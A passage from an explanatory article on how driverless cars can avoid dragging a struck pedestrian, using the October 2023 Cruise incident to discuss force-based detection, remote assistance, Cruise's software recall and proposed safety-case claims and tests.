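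A more sensitive system would react earlier, but the signal can be faint. Dragging a 70 kg person along a road might take 400 newtons, if the friction is about 0.6 of the person's weight. On an 1,800 kg car, that has the same effect as a slope of just over 2 percent. San Francisco's streets are often far steeper, so the software would need a very accurate measurement of the slope. A curb or pothole could also trigger a false alarm, although a needless stop at walking pace does little harm.

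This safeguard should limit the harm when the others have failed, but it can detect a person only after the vehicle has started to drag them.

### Asking a remote assistant

A remote assistant can recognize things the software was never trained to detect. Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified regardless of public pressure to clear the road. If the Cruise car had waited for an answer on October 2, someone who could see and hear the bumps would have had a chance to stop it. The supervised pullover in Santa Monica in January 2026 suggests the arrangement can work, at least when the person who was hit has visibly walked away.

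The connection may fail because the crash has damaged an antenna or the local network is busy. The car then has to stay still until someone reaches it, which took Cruise's field contractors at least 10 minutes on October 2. If a driverless vehicle's system depends on remote capabilities, the European Union's approval rules require the manufacturer to include failures of those capabilities in its test scenarios.

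Hurried staff are harder to test for. An assistant who handles many cars, and whose manager tracks how long each one blocks a lane, will learn to approve movement quickly. A screen that already labels the event a minor collision makes this worse. The company could require the assistant to mark where the struck person is before the approval button becomes available. An assistant who can't find the person would then have to say so instead of assuming the road is clear.

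Remote staff can't see into the car's blind spots either, so sometimes only someone on the street can tell whether a person is under the car. The people who gathered around the Cruise car looked underneath it. A remote assistant could use the car's voice link to ask a bystander to look, and could call an ambulance at the same time.

### Cruise's software remedy

Cruise wrote that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2, but did not say how. The update could have done any of the following:

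- located impacts more accurately
- treated a doubtful location as a frontal impact
- held the car still after every collision with a person

These options differ greatly in how much protection they would give. With more accurate locations alone, the car would still pull over whenever the software assigned high confidence to a wrong location. Treating doubtful locations as frontal impacts helps only if the software flags them as uncertain. Holding still after every such collision is much safer, but it still depends on detecting the contact.

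The recall report doesn't mention recognizing limbs in camera images or waiting for remote staff. Cruise first installed the update in test cars with a human supervisor, who could have stopped a wrong pullover, and planned to install it in its driverless cars before returning them to service. Cruise has since closed, and no public results show how the update handled a real collision with a person.

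### What a safety case should claim

Safety cases will soon matter more because the UN regulation for driverless systems is in its last formal stage. A United Nations notice (2026) gives July 28 as the draft's submission date and starts a six-month period before it counts as adopted.

The company should claim that after any contact that may have involved a person, the car does not move under its own power until someone or something has established where that person is. It should then list the exceptions, such as a railway crossing, and state how often it expects the safeguard to fail. Claiming only that the car "reaches a minimal risk condition after a collision" would be too weak, because the Cruise car was trying to do that.

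| Part of the claim | A test that could support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices soft contact | Push dummies against each body panel at walking pace, in rain and traffic noise | A contact that leaves no record |
| It holds still even when the software is wrong | Feed it a false impact location, a faulty map and a deleted track, one at a time and together | Any turn of the wheels |
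| It does not mistake a hidden person for a clear road | Place adult and child dummies under the floor and against each wheel, some with no limbs showing | The car releases itself |
| Remote staff find the person | Mix staged crashes into their normal work without warning, and cut the connection in some | Approval to move with a dummy in place |
| Waiting does not create a greater danger | Count false alarms and blocked minutes in supervised driving | Long or frequent needless stops |

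A company that relied only on official examples could miss these tests. The European Union's rules include a sample table of objects that a driverless vehicle may encounter. The table lists animals, debris and shopping carts as potentially "static in lane", but lists pedestrians only as crossing the road or walking beside it. The rules also require manufacturers to add other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and a person under the car has clearly been one of them since October 2023.

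A company can also use the comparison of risks to work out how many tests it needs. In the city example, the car could safely move at once only if the chance of a person being in contact with it was below 1 in 10,000. That chance was 1 in 100 before any check, so the check used to release the car would have to miss fewer than 1 in 100 trapped people. As with simulated impacts, showing this would take about 300 varied tests without a miss. A company could run them with dummies on a test track in a few weeks. If the check missed even one dummy, the company should find out why before running more tests.
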